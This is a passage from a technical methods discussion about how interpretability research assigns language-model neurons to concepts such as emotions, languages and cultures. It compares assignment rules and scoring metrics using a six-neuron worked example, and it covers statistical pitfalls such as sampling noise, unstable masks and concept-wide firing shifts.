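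| Neuron | Argmax | Threshold at 0.40 | Threshold at 0.515 | Pool and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anger | Anger | Anger | Anger, and tied with B for neutral and surprise |
| B | Sadness | Sadness | Sadness | Sadness, and tied with A for neutral and surprise |
| C | Anger | None | None | None |
| D | Anger | Anger and joy | None | Joy |

D can be an anger neuron, a joy neuron, both or neither, even though its profile does not change. It becomes a joy neuron under pool and rank because A has already filled the only place in the anger mask. With two places per mask, D would be in both masks.

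### Five masks can be disjoint or identical

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues study five emotions, and their pool is five times the size of one mask, so the masks can divide the entire pool without sharing neurons. This happens, for example, if the pool consists of five equal groups of neurons with profiles like A's, each group peaking on a different emotion.

The same rule can also produce five identical masks. With all six example neurons, an activity bar of 0.40 and one neuron per mask, the pool has five places. The bar removes C, so the other five neurons, including E, fill the pool. E fires more often than the others on every emotion, so each of the five masks contains only E. If C had stayed, it would have taken the last place in the pool and kept E out, even though C fires too rarely to rank first for any emotion.

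If the masks are identical, the average self–cross gap is exactly zero regardless of what the neurons do. Switching off the "anger" mask would be the same intervention as switching off the "joy" mask, so both would change anger accuracy by the same amount. A researcher might conclude from the zero gap that the model has no emotion-specific neurons, even though the assignment rule guaranteed that gap.

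In a real model, the pool is a small part of the network, so a neuron as unselective as E should usually fall outside it. But the filter only compares neurons with each other. If most neurons fire about equally often on all emotions, even the 2.5% with the lowest entropy may have fairly flat profiles, and the ones that fire most often can rank at the top for several emotions.

The pool is fixed at five times the size of one mask, so with more than five concepts, some masks must overlap. Researchers who apply the rule to more concepts may want to enlarge the pool, though this would admit less selective neurons.

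### How the emotion-recognition study assigned its neurons

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman give less detail about LAPE in their study of emotion recognition. They say they rank neurons by a score for each emotion, but the entropy they define for LAPE gives each neuron a single value across all emotions, so it can't rank neurons separately for each emotion by itself. They don't describe the missing step. It could be any of the three rules, and argmax would be the simplest.

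For every method it compares, the paper selects the same fraction of neurons for each emotion. Argmax and threshold rules usually give masks of different sizes, so either would need an extra step to equalize them. One option is to go through the neurons from lowest to highest entropy, adding each to the mask of its top emotion until that mask is full. Pool and rank produces masks of equal size without an extra step.

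All three people who wrote the recognition study also worked on the later speech-generation study, which uses pool and rank. Pool and rank is therefore a plausible guess for the recognition study, but the two papers don't define all their methods alike. MAD, a score explained in the next section, is based on the size of positive gate values in one paper and on firing probabilities in the other. The definition of LAPE masks could have changed too.

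In one experiment in the recognition study that amplifies several masks at once, a neuron that belongs to more than one mask receives only the largest of the gains those masks would give it. This rule suggests that at least some of the study's methods could produce overlapping masks, but it doesn't show whether LAPE is one of them, because LAP and MAD can both put one neuron in several masks.

The missing detail could change which neurons the intervention targets. Suppose the anger mask has room for one neuron and there are four candidates, A, B, C and D. Assigning neurons by argmax and then filling the mask in order of entropy selects D, which has the lowest entropy of the three neurons assigned to anger. Pool and rank selects A, which fires most often on anger. Deactivating D might harm joy as much as anger, while deactivating A might harm only anger, yet a paper using either method would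 report its result as the effect of a LAPE mask for anger.

### When the groups are too small for the masks

Equal mask sizes make it easier to compare concepts, since switching off more neurons tends to do more damage. But an entropy filter doesn't produce equal numbers of neurons for each concept. Suppose it selects 1,000 neurons, and argmax divides them as follows:

| Concept | Neurons in the group | Shortage for a mask of 100 |
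|---|---|---|
| Anger | 500 | 0 |
| Joy | 300 | 0 |
| Neutral | 100 | 0 |
| Sadness | 60 | 40 |
| Surprise | 40 | 60 |

If each neuron is assigned only to the concept for which its firing probability is highest, some concepts here will get fewer than 100 neurons. The researcher can accept smaller masks for sadness and surprise, but then a weak effect for surprise may only mean that the mask was small. Cutting every mask to 40 neurons makes the effects comparable again, but it leaves 800 of the selected neurons untested, and masks that small may have no measurable effect.

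Another option is to relax the entropy cut-off until every group has at least 100 neurons. If the proportions stay the same, this requires keeping 2,500 neurons, because only 4% of them prefer surprise. The neurons in the surprise mask would then be less selective than those in the anger mask, which could still be limited to the 100 most selective from a group of 1,250.

Pool and rank fills every mask from the original 1,000 neurons, so at least 60 of the 100 neurons in the surprise mask must fire more often on another emotion. The number could be higher, because a neuron that fires most often on surprise, but still rarely, can rank below an anger neuron that fires often on everything. Every mask contains exactly 100 neurons, so the shortage of surprise neurons can't be seen from the mask sizes.

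Real groups can be just as uneven. In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, adding up the counts that Tang and colleagues give for each layer produces these totals for the threshold rule:

| Language | Share of training data | Neurons in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| English | 33.68% | 445 |
| Chinese | 18.13% | 653 |
| French | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 12.16% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 3.04% | 551 |
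| Indonesian | 1.39% | 2,823 |

Only Indonesian has at least 1,000 neurons in this selection. Apart from Vietnamese, the languages with less training data have larger masks. English also has by far the smallest mask in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with 836 neurons against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer specific neurons because it dominates that model's training data. Alternatively, many neurons useful for English may also fire on the other languages, which would make their entropy too high for selection. In that case, a small English mask wouldn't mean that the model uses few neurons for English.

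Gurgurov and colleagues found between 1,150 (Georgian) and 6,020 (Welsh) neurons per language in Llama 3.1 8B. They retrain the weights attached to each neuron, so the assignment also determines how much of the model can change, from 14.1 million weights for Georgian to 74.0 million for Welsh. They suggest that the counts might vary because the languages differ in complexity and in how much language-specific signal the text collection captured. Georgian's low count is somewhat surprising, because the language has its own alphabet and no close relative among the twelve languages.

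It would help if papers reported the size of each group before the masks are filled or trimmed, and how many neurons in each final mask prefer a different concept. Both numbers can be computed from the firing profiles without running the model again.

### Exclusive or shared membership

Argmax assigns a neuron to only one mask, whereas the other two rules can assign it to several. Exclusive assignment makes some experiments easier to interpret. If the anger and joy masks share no neurons, any damage to joy from deactivating the anger mask can't come from neurons in the joy mask. If the masks do share neurons, some of that damage may come from neurons already labelled as joy neurons, so it doesn't necessarily mean the anger mask is wrong.

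Exclusive masks also prevent conflicting edits. Tang and colleagues got LLaMA-2 to answer a Spanish question in Chinese by setting the Spanish neurons to zero and raising the Chinese neurons to their average activation for Chinese. A neuron in both masks can't take both values. This problem should be greatest for related languages, which share neurons according to *Language Arithmetics* (2025). But that study also steers models by deactivating unwanted languages and activating desired ones, and it reports that this works better when the languages are typologically similar, so shared neurons may not be a serious obstacle.

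The main argument for shared membership is that exclusive masks can leave out neurons the model uses for a concept. If neuron D helps the model recognise both anger and joy, argmax puts it only in the anger mask. Deactivating the joy mask then leaves D active, and joy accuracy may barely fall even though the model relies heavily on D. Someone who wants to remove everything the model uses for joy, or retrain everything it uses for Slovak, has good reason to include neurons that also serve another concept.

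Shared membership also preserves information about how concepts are related in the model. Argmax would have hidden the overlap between Chinese and Japanese by splitting the shared neurons between the two masks, often based on small differences in firing probability.

For an experiment meant to show that a mask is specific to one concept, it seems better to leave neurons like D out of both masks than to label them arbitrarily. For removal or retraining, including them in both seems better. Neither choice shows what the shared neurons do, but the researcher can find out by testing them on their own. For Chinese and Japanese, this means deactivating three groups separately: neurons above the bar only for Chinese, only for Japanese, and for both. If deactivating the first group harms Japanese as much as deactivating the third does, the shared neurons can't fully explain the cross-effect.

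This approach assigns each neuron to exactly one group but lets it have more than one concept, much as Kadota and colleagues wanted for the genes shared by the liver and the gall bladder. But five emotions allow 31 combinations and seven languages allow 127, so many groups would be too small to test. A researcher could still create separate groups for the few combinations that contain many neurons. D would then belong to an anger-and-joy group, and deactivating that group would show whether it matters for anger, joy or both.

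## Scores computed separately for each concept

All the rules so far start with neurons that an entropy filter has selected, then assign them to concepts. A concept-conditioned score combines ranking and assignment by ranking neurons separately for each concept and using the top-ranked ones as that concept's mask.

```
for each concept c:
    sort all neurons by score[n][c], highest first
    mask[c] = the first r*N neurons
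```

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used this procedure to look for neurons tied to 25 cultural groups in models that answer questions about images. Each mask contained 1% of the neurons. They compared three scores of this kind: LAP, MAD (mean activation difference) and a margin score that they introduced under the name ConAct. Here are the same three scores for the six example neurons:

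| Neuron | Profile (anger, joy, neutral, sadness, surprise) | LAP for anger | MAD for anger | Margin | Margin goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Anger |
| B | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Sadness |
| C | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Anger |
| D | 0.45, 0.43, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.02 | Anger |
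| E | 0.95, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Anger |
| F | 0.05, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0 | Four-way tie |

The three scores disagree about the best anger neuron. It is E by LAP, F by MAD and A by the margin score.

### LAP: how often the neuron fires

LAP is the firing probability $P_n^{(c)}$. It is the only score in this section that stays the same when the researcher changes the list of concepts, but neurons that fire on nearly everything rank highly for every concept. When each mask holds two neurons, E is in all five masks. F takes the second place in the joy, neutral and surprise masks and ties with B for second place in the sadness mask.

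### MAD: how far the neuron departs from its average

MAD compares a neuron's response to one concept with its average response. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues use firing probabilities and drop the sign of the difference:

$$\text{MAD}_n^{(c)} = \left|P_n^{(c)} - \bar P_n\right|, \qquad \bar P_n = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c'} P_n^{(c')},$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts. E's average is 0.83, so its score for anger is only 0.12. A's average is 0.20, so its score is 0.40. Subtracting the average fixes LAP's main problem.

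Other versions of MAD compare the concept with the average over the *remaining* concepts. This makes no difference to the ranking, because

$$P_n^{(c)} - \bar P_n = \frac{k-1}{k}\left(P_n^{(c)} - \bar P_n^{(\text{others})}\right),$$

so with five emotions every score is simply 0.8 times as large. Dropping the sign matters much more. F fires on 5% of anger tokens, far below its average of 49%, and gets 0.44 for anger, which is more than A gets. In general, turning a profile upside down (replacing each firing probability with one minus itself) leaves unsigned MAD unchanged.

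Suppose F ends up in the anger mask and the researcher sets it to zero. F's gate is already closed on 95% of anger tokens, so zeroing it usually changes little there. On the other four emotions, F fires on 60% of tokens, and zeroing it removes all of that activity. The intervention would therefore mostly affect speech that isn't angry. If F's firing makes the model less likely to predict anger, zeroing F might lead the model to label more clips as angry, and accuracy on anger clips could rise.

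Amplifying F wouldn't work either, because doubling a closed gate's value doesn't open it. On the few anger tokens where F does fire, amplifying it strengthens a signal that normally accompanies other emotions, which could push the model away from anger.

F can outscore A only because it is unusually active, so neurons like F may be fairly rare at the top of a MAD ranking. A firing probability can't fall below zero, so it can be below a neuron's average by at most that average. In the language models that *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* studied, gates are positive only about a quarter of the time. A neuron with that average can score at most 0.25 for a concept on which it is silent, but up to 0.75 for one on which it always fires.

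With only two concepts, though, unsigned MAD gives each neuron the same score for both, because the neuron's two firing probabilities are equally far from their average. The two masks are therefore identical. Keeping the sign prevents this and also moves F to the bottom of the anger ranking.

D scores positively for both anger (0.25) and joy (0.23), so the sign doesn't help decide which emotion to assign it to. D scores well for both because MAD compares each peak with an average of five values, only one of which is the other peak.

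### An unclear definition in the emotion-recognition study

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman have published more than one version of their emotion-recognition paper, and the definition of MAD changed between them. Version 1 defines it as a signed difference in activation magnitude:

$$\text{MAD}_n^{(c)} = M_n^{(c)} - \bar M_n^{(\text{others})},$$

where $M_n^{(c)}$ is the sum of the neuron's positive gate values on concept $c$, divided by the number of tokens. A neuron that opens wide on anger can therefore beat one that opens slightly but more often. The later version defines MAD as the absolute deviation of firing probability, as in the culture study. The main table of results is identical in both versions, so the rule behind its MAD numbers is unclear.

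### The margin score: how far ahead the top concept is

The margin score compares a neuron's highest firing probability with its second highest, and credits the difference only to the top concept:

$$\text{margin}_n^{(c)} = \begin{cases} P_n^{(1)} - P_n^{(2)} & \text{if } c \text{ is the neuron's top concept},\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $P_n^{(1)}$ and $P_n^{(2)}$ are the two highest values in the profile. The later version of the emotion-recognition paper uses zero in place of minus infinity. This matters only if a mask has more places than there are neurons with a positive margin for its concept.

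The score gives each neuron the same label as argmax, but it also measures how clearly the neuron prefers that concept. With a margin of 0.02, D ranks last among the four neurons that prefer anger, whereas filling the mask in order of entropy would put it first.

The margin score also produces an odd result, ranking E second for anger even though entropy ranks it last of the six. The margin is a difference, not a ratio, so E's 15 points beat C's 5 and the margin score keeps E. E probably doesn't belong in an anger mask, because it fires on 80% of the tokens from every other emotion, and deactivating it would remove that activity too. A researcher could exclude such neurons by also requiring the top firing probability to be, say, twice the second highest.

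Zhao, Choenni and colleagues introduced the margin score because they worried that a large deviation from the mean may reflect a neuron's general variability rather than specialisation. In two of their three models, they found that about 10% and 12% of neurons had a standard deviation across cultures larger than their mean. That statistic doesn't separate variability from specialisation very well, because a neuron that fires on only one of 25 cultures, the most specialised kind possible, has a standard deviation almost five times its mean. D is a better argument for the margin score, since a comparison with the runner-up reveals a second peak that the mean hides.

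But comparing with the runner-up also makes the score very sensitive to closely related concepts. If we add frustration to the list and A fires on it 55% of the time, A's margin falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the same as C's. Similarly, a neuron that responds to Indian food would have small margins if the list had separate entries for Hindi, Marathi and Tamil speakers in India. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues pool all the Indian entries in their dataset into one culture, which avoids this. They do the same for Indonesia and for the Spanish-speaking countries.

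### Average precision: the neuron as a detector

LAP, unsigned MAD and the margin score use only how often a gate is positive, whereas average precision uses the order of the activation values. It treats the neuron as a detector for one concept and measures how well the neuron's activation ranks inputs of that concept above all other inputs.

To compute it, the researcher sorts the inputs by the neuron's activation, highest first. At each input that belongs to the concept, the precision is the fraction of inputs down to that point that belong to it. The score is the average of these fractions:

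$$\text{AP}_n^{(c)} = \frac{1}{m_c}\sum_{i \,\in\, c} \frac{\text{inputs of concept } c \text{ ranked no lower than } i}{\text{rank of } i},$$

where $m_c$ is the number of inputs with the label $c$. If a neuron ranks two anger clips first and third out of five, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of inputs that have the label.

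Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used this score to find neurons for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Their inputs were the 60 short statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each written to measure one trait. They recorded each neuron's value at the statement's last token, just before the nonlinear function, and selected the top neurons separately for each trait.

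The profiles of A to F don't include activation values, but a simplified version shows what average precision rewards. If all tokens on which a neuron fires are tied for first place, all the others are tied for last, and the $k$ concepts are equally common, then

$$\text{AP}_n^{(c)} = \frac{1}{k} + P_n^{(c)}\left(q_n^{(c)} - \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

where $q_n^{(c)}$ is the concept's share of the neuron's firing, as in the entropy formula. A neuron needs both a high share and a high firing probability. For anger, A scores 0.44, D 0.31, E 0.23, C 0.22, and B and F 0.19, where chance is 0.20. This seems the most sensible ranking so far. E is close to chance because anger makes up only 23% of its firing, and C is close to chance because it rarely fires at all.

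Computing the score requires all the activation values, or at least their order, not just counts. It also requires enough inputs. Harada and Hamada had only 12 statements per trait, and their main model has about 459,000 units, so some units will activate more strongly on a trait's statements than on others by chance.

They found that the top 10% of units for one trait overlapped much less with the top 10% for another than random sets would, and took this as a sign that most of these units belong to a single trait. Part of that separation comes from the score, because a unit that ranks extraversion statements highest has to rank the others lower. A high score for one trait therefore makes a high score for another less likely, even if the activations are pure noise. Comparing the overlap with the overlap under shuffled labels would account for this. The masks in their interventions were also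 much larger, at 30% of the units in a layer or in the whole model, so some of the five masks must overlap.

### Mutual information, shared out among the concepts

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, give each pair of neuron and concept two scores. *Saliency* is the mutual information between the neuron's activation and a yes-or-no label for the concept, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Selectivity* is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

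$$\text{selectivity}_n^{(c)} = \frac{\text{saliency}_n^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} \text{saliency}_n^{(c')}}.$$

The division is the same as in LAPE, but without the entropy step, which discards the label. The table shows both scores for anger, again computed only from whether the neuron fired and assuming equal numbers of tokens. Saliency is in nats and is not rescaled, which doesn't affect the selectivity values.

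| Neuron | Saliency for anger | Selectivity for anger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.106 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.042 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.016 | 0.84 |
| F | 0.115 | 0.83 |

F scores higher than A on both measures. Silence can be as informative as firing, so mutual information, like unsigned MAD, doesn't distinguish a neuron that fires for anger from one that goes silent. E has the highest selectivity because, although its firing carries little information about anger, it carries even less about the other emotions.

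Knauer and colleagues deal with the problem of neurons like E by looking for pairs that no other pair beats on both scores. Among these six neurons, only E and F pass that test for anger. A researcher who builds masks this way should first remove neurons that fire less often on the concept than elsewhere.

Selectivity also depends on how many concepts there are. Knauer and colleagues studied a network that makes predictions from tables of hospital records. Their concepts were diagnosis codes at three levels of detail, with 24 broad categories and about 300 codes at each of the two finer levels. Selectivity was visibly higher for the broad categories, which Knauer and colleagues attribute to fewer concepts sharing the total.

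Their method includes a useful test for chance results. They shuffle the labels many times and recompute the scores, keeping each patient's labels together so that related diagnoses stay related. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. A significance test can leave a concept's mask empty if no neurons pass, which cannot happen when the mask is made from the top 1% of neurons for that concept.

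*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used an earlier version of the method, which shows how a ranking can mislead. For each concept, Knauer and Rodner calculated the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information as a given neuron, took the negative logarithm of that fraction, and divided up those values instead of the mutual information itself. The neuron with the most mutual information for a concept therefore gets the maximum value, even if that amount is small. In one task, a neuron had the maximum value for transport accidents, but its selectivity was only 0.30 and the result was not statistically significant. The highest selectivity they reported was 0.73, and they concluded that they had found no neurons that respond almost exclusively to one concept.

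### Separating one language from several

Most of these scores give D a number for anger and another for joy, and the margin score gives it a label that hardly means anything. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, a paper from September 2026, allows the label to be a group of concepts. For each neuron, its comparison of gate-value distributions works as follows:

1. Make a histogram of its gate values for each language, using 100,000 tokens per language.
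2. For every pair of languages, measure the *overlap* of the two histograms, which is the area they share. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.
3. Divide the languages into two groups so that the most similar pair across the divide overlaps as little as possible.
4. Take the smaller group as the neuron's language set.
5. Keep the neuron only if the largest overlap across the divide is below a threshold.

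If the set contains one language, the paper calls the neuron a single-language neuron. Otherwise it is a multi-language neuron.

If the example neurons' gates had only two values, on and off, the overlap between two concepts would be one minus the difference between their firing probabilities. A would separate anger from the rest with an overlap of 0.50, and B would do the same for sadness. D would best separate anger and joy from the other three, with an overlap of 0.61, so it would become an anger-and-joy neuron. A threshold of 0.65 would exclude E and C, which have overlaps of 0.85 and 0.95.

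F separates anger from the rest with an overlap of 0.45, so it too becomes an anger neuron. Here that is deliberate, because the method is designed to find languages with unusual activations in either direction. Including neurons like F also suits the paper's intervention, which replaces a neuron's value with its average over the other languages. On anger inputs, this would activate F and could show whether its inactivity matters, whereas setting F to zero would change it little.

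The paper's results for Chinese show why groups can be useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, 93% of the neurons that the method associated with Chinese were multi-language neurons, and most of the Chinese neurons belonged to the group for Chinese and Japanese. Argmax would have assigned each of these to only one of the two languages.

Firing probabilities can also be used to group neurons. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities?*, count the languages on which a selected neuron exceeds a threshold. They call the neuron language-specific if it does so on one language, language-related if on several but not all, and general if on all of them. To select the neurons, they subtract a multiple of the highest firing probability from the entropy. Lower scores are better, so this favours active neurons like A over rarely active ones like C. The multiple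 needs some care, because if it were 1, E would score 0.66, nearly as good as A's 0.63. They choose it automatically to keep general neurons out of the selection.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* assigned 232 neurons to Chinese and Japanese and 129 to French and Spanish, while Zhang and colleagues' method assigned 407 and 467. LAPE found only about a third of the paper's single-language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

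Using a single split limits the method in some ways. If one language has unusually high gate values and another has unusually low ones, the label includes only the more isolated of the two. If the languages' gate values are spread out evenly, each overlapping with its neighbours, the neuron may fail the threshold even though the languages at the two ends are far apart. There may also be no "smaller group" when the number of languages is even, since six languages could split into three and three. This could not happen in the paper, which used seven languages.

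### Sanity checks for the scores

A score should at least be able to tell the right concept for a neuron from one that is clearly worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics this way, on vision and language models. Each metric measures how well a concept describes a neuron. They took a neuron and its correct or best concept, and made the labels worse in two ways:

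- In the *missing labels test*, they removed the concept's label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which makes the concept too narrow.
- In the *extra labels test*, they added the label to random other inputs until twice as many had it, which makes the concept too broad.

A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 score, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC).

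Some of the score names are confusing because Oikarinen and colleagues use the concept to predict the neuron's activity, rather than the reverse. Their "precision" is the probability that the neuron is active given the concept, the same quantity as LAP. Harada and Hamada's average precision corresponds to Oikarinen and colleagues' "inverse AUPRC", not to the AUPRC that passed.

| Score in this section | Nearest metric tested | Missing labels (real, simulated) | Extra labels (real, simulated) | Result |
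|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | Precision | 46%, 0% | 100%, 100% | Fails |
| Signed MAD | MAD | 60%, 60% | 99%, 100% | Fails |
| Average precision | Inverse AUPRC | 99%, 100% | 96%, 90% | Borderline |

Each percentage is the share of neurons for which the score fell. For average precision, this was 89.5% on simulated neurons, just below the 90% mark, and Oikarinen and colleagues call their results for it inconclusive. The tests did not cover unsigned MAD, the margin score or mutual information normalised across concepts.

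LAP fails because it can't distinguish "anger" from an arbitrary part of anger. If half of the anger tokens lose their label at random, A still fires on about 60% of the tokens that keep it, so its score doesn't change.

MAD's failure is less worrying for the emotion studies. When anger is one of five equally common emotions, the unlabelled anger tokens raise A's average on "everything else" from 0.10 to about 0.16, so signed MAD falls from 0.50 to 0.44. If anger made up only one token in a thousand, the same change would lower the score by less than 0.001, too little to count as a fall in these tests. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that rare concepts were the main cause of failures. A fixed list of emotions also doesn't normally include "half of anger" as a competing label, though a list of diagnosis codes at several levels of detail does include narrower versions of the same concept.

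Their other experiment is closer to building masks. They used neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, scored every pair of neuron and concept, and measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, precision 0.80, MAD 0.70 and inverse AUPRC 0.69. Precision's good result probably doesn't carry over to LAP. For this metric, Oikarinen and colleagues counted each neuron as active on the same fraction of inputs, those where its activation was highest, so a neuron like E had no advantage.

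Correlation did best in that experiment and also passed both sanity checks. For a yes-or-no label it is closely related to signed MAD:

$$\text{correlation}_n^{(c)} = \frac{\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}}{\sigma_n}\left(\mu_n^{(c)} - \mu_n^{(\text{others})}\right),$$

where $p_c$ is the fraction of inputs that have the label, the two $\mu$ values are the neuron's average activity with and without it, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of its activity. Dividing by $\sigma_n$ stops neurons with large activations from ranking highly just because of their scale.

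A researcher who has already counted firings for LAP could compute this correlation from the same counts. If the emotions are equally common, the correlations with anger are 0.50 for A, 0.31 for D, 0.16 for E, 0.14 for C, −0.13 for B and −0.44 for F. A is now first and F is last. D's correlation with joy is 0.29, almost as high as its correlation with anger, so the researcher still has to decide whether one neuron may belong to two masks.

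## Errors to look for before intervening

All the assignment rules depend on estimated firing probabilities, and errors in those estimates can put a neuron in the wrong mask. Researchers can catch many of these errors before intervening, which saves a lot of computing time. The experiments for *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* took about 1,000 GPU-hours, most of them for interventions and comparatively few for recording activations.

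Most of the checks use only the recorded activations, but they require separate firing counts for each utterance (one speech clip or one passage of text). A researcher who saved only the totals for each concept would have to run the model again.

### Sampling noise

Suppose that neuron D's true firing probabilities are 0.45 for anger and 0.43 for joy, and that a researcher has 2,000 tokens for each emotion. If the tokens are independent, the standard error of the difference is

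$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{2000} + \frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{2000}} \approx 0.016.$$

The true difference of 0.02 is about 1.3 standard errors, so joy scores higher in roughly 10% of samples, and argmax labels D as a joy neuron. With 20,000 tokens per emotion, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the order almost never flips.

Noise can also make a neuron appear to prefer one emotion when it has no preference. Suppose a neuron's true firing rate is 0.5 for each of five emotions. With 2,000 independent tokens per emotion, its highest estimated rate will exceed its second highest by about 0.007 on average, and argmax will assign it to the emotion with the highest estimate. An entropy filter should remove this neuron because its profile is almost flat. Ranking by margin puts it near the bottom, but a mask could still include it if there aren't enough neurons with larger margins to fill the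 mask.

Unequal amounts of data skew these accidental labels toward the concept with the least data. If surprise has 500 tokens and the other four emotions have 20,000 each, the estimate for surprise varies the most, so it is the highest for about 44% of such flat neurons instead of the 20% expected with equal data. A surprisingly large group for the concept with the least data is a warning sign. The simplest fix is to use the same amount of data for every concept. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman similarly capped the number of correctly answered clips per emotion.

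A researcher can find out how large a margin chance can produce by shuffling the labels among the utterances and recomputing every neuron's margin, much as Knauer and colleagues did with their scores. Neurons whose real margins are no larger than the typical shuffled ones are best left unassigned.

### Resampling whole utterances

Tokens from one utterance are rarely independent. D might fire through most of a shouted clip and hardly at all in a quiet one, in which case each extra token from the same clip adds little information. For clips with $m$ tokens each, $n$ tokens in total are worth only about

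$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens, where $\rho$ is the correlation between D's firing on two tokens from the same clip. If 20,000 tokens come from 200 clips of 100 tokens each, and the correlation is 0.1, they are worth about 1,800 independent tokens. The chance of the wrong order is then back to about 11%.

The researcher doesn't need to know this correlation, because resampling whole utterances takes it into account automatically:

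```
repeat 100 times:
    for each concept c:
        draw utterances labelled c at random, with replacement,
        until there are as many as in the original data
        P[n][c] = firings / tokens in the drawn utterances
    apply the filter and the assignment rule again
    record the label or labels of every neuron
```

Drawing with replacement means some utterances appear more than once and others not at all. The filter needs to be repeated as well as the rule, because a neuron can also move in or out of the selection. If a few speakers recorded many clips each, it would be better to resample speakers rather than utterances, since clips from one speaker tend to resemble each other.

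In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) replaced a neuron's single label with a set of possible labels. They resampled the images used to label neurons in an image classifier 100 times and counted how often each concept ranked first. They then added concepts to the set, most frequent first, until it covered at least 95 of the 100 results. For D with 2,000 independent tokens per emotion, about 90 resamples would give anger and 10 would give joy, so the set would contain both.

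They also derived a bound on the probability of choosing the wrong concept. For common scores, the bound shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset multiplied by the square of the gap between the best concept's score and the next best. Halving the gap therefore requires four times as much data for the same reliability. Their guarantee for the label sets seems too strong, though, because the proof treats the 100 resamples as independent datasets when they all come from the same dataset and share its peculiarities.

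Resampling only measures whether a label is stable. With 20,000 independent tokens per emotion, nearly every resample would label D as an anger neuron, but D would still fire on 43% of joy tokens. High agreement between resamples is therefore not evidence that a neuron responds to only one concept.

A mask as a whole can also be unstable, because neurons near the cut-off move in and out. The usual measure of overlap between two masks is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no neurons.

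Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured how stable the selection is for neurons that are supposed to predict whether a language model will answer a question wrongly. They found the neurons by training a classifier that relies on as few of them as possible. In Gemma 3 4B, it selected between 4 and 10 neurons, depending on the set of questions. When they repeated the procedure on five resamples of the training data, the average Jaccard similarity between the selections was 0.47 for trivia questions, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web search questions. They suggest 0.7 as the minimum for a stable selection.

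The selected neurons did help to predict wrong answers, very well for the biomedical questions. The instability probably comes from neurons that behave alike. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier hadn't selected, so the classifier could often use one in place of the other. This problem should be smaller for the scores in the previous section, which rate each neuron separately and so give two nearly identical neurons nearly identical ranks. Low Jaccard values are also less alarming for masks this small, because two four-neuron masks differing in one neuron have a similarity of only 0.6.

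### One concept can raise firing everywhere

Joyful clips might be louder or contain fewer pauses than the others, which could make most neurons fire slightly more often on them. Suppose this adds 0.03 to every neuron's firing probability for joy. D now has 0.45 for anger and 0.46 for joy, so argmax assigns it to the joy mask. F, which had a four-way tie, is also assigned to joy. A and B keep their labels because their highest probabilities are far above their others.

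C keeps its anger label too, but its profile changes from (0.06, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.06, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). This raises its entropy from 1.23 to 1.31, so it would no longer pass the earlier cut-off of 1.30. A small shift matters most for neurons that rarely fire, and can remove them before we apply the assignment rule.

To detect a shift like this, the researcher can average the firing probabilities of all neurons for each concept and compare the averages. *Centring by concept* then subtracts each concept's average:

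$$\hat P_n^{(c)} = P_n^{(c)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n'=1}^{N} P_{n'}^{(c)},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. If the average neuron fires on 28% of joy tokens and 25% of tokens from every other emotion, D's centred values are 0.20 for anger and 0.18 for joy, and it goes back to the anger mask.

After centring, argmax assigns a neuron to the concept for which its firing is highest relative to other neurons, which may not be the concept on which it fires most often. A threshold set for the original probabilities no longer applies. Centred values can also be negative, so they can't be used in the entropy formula. Centring the neurons that have already passed the filter won't bring back C.

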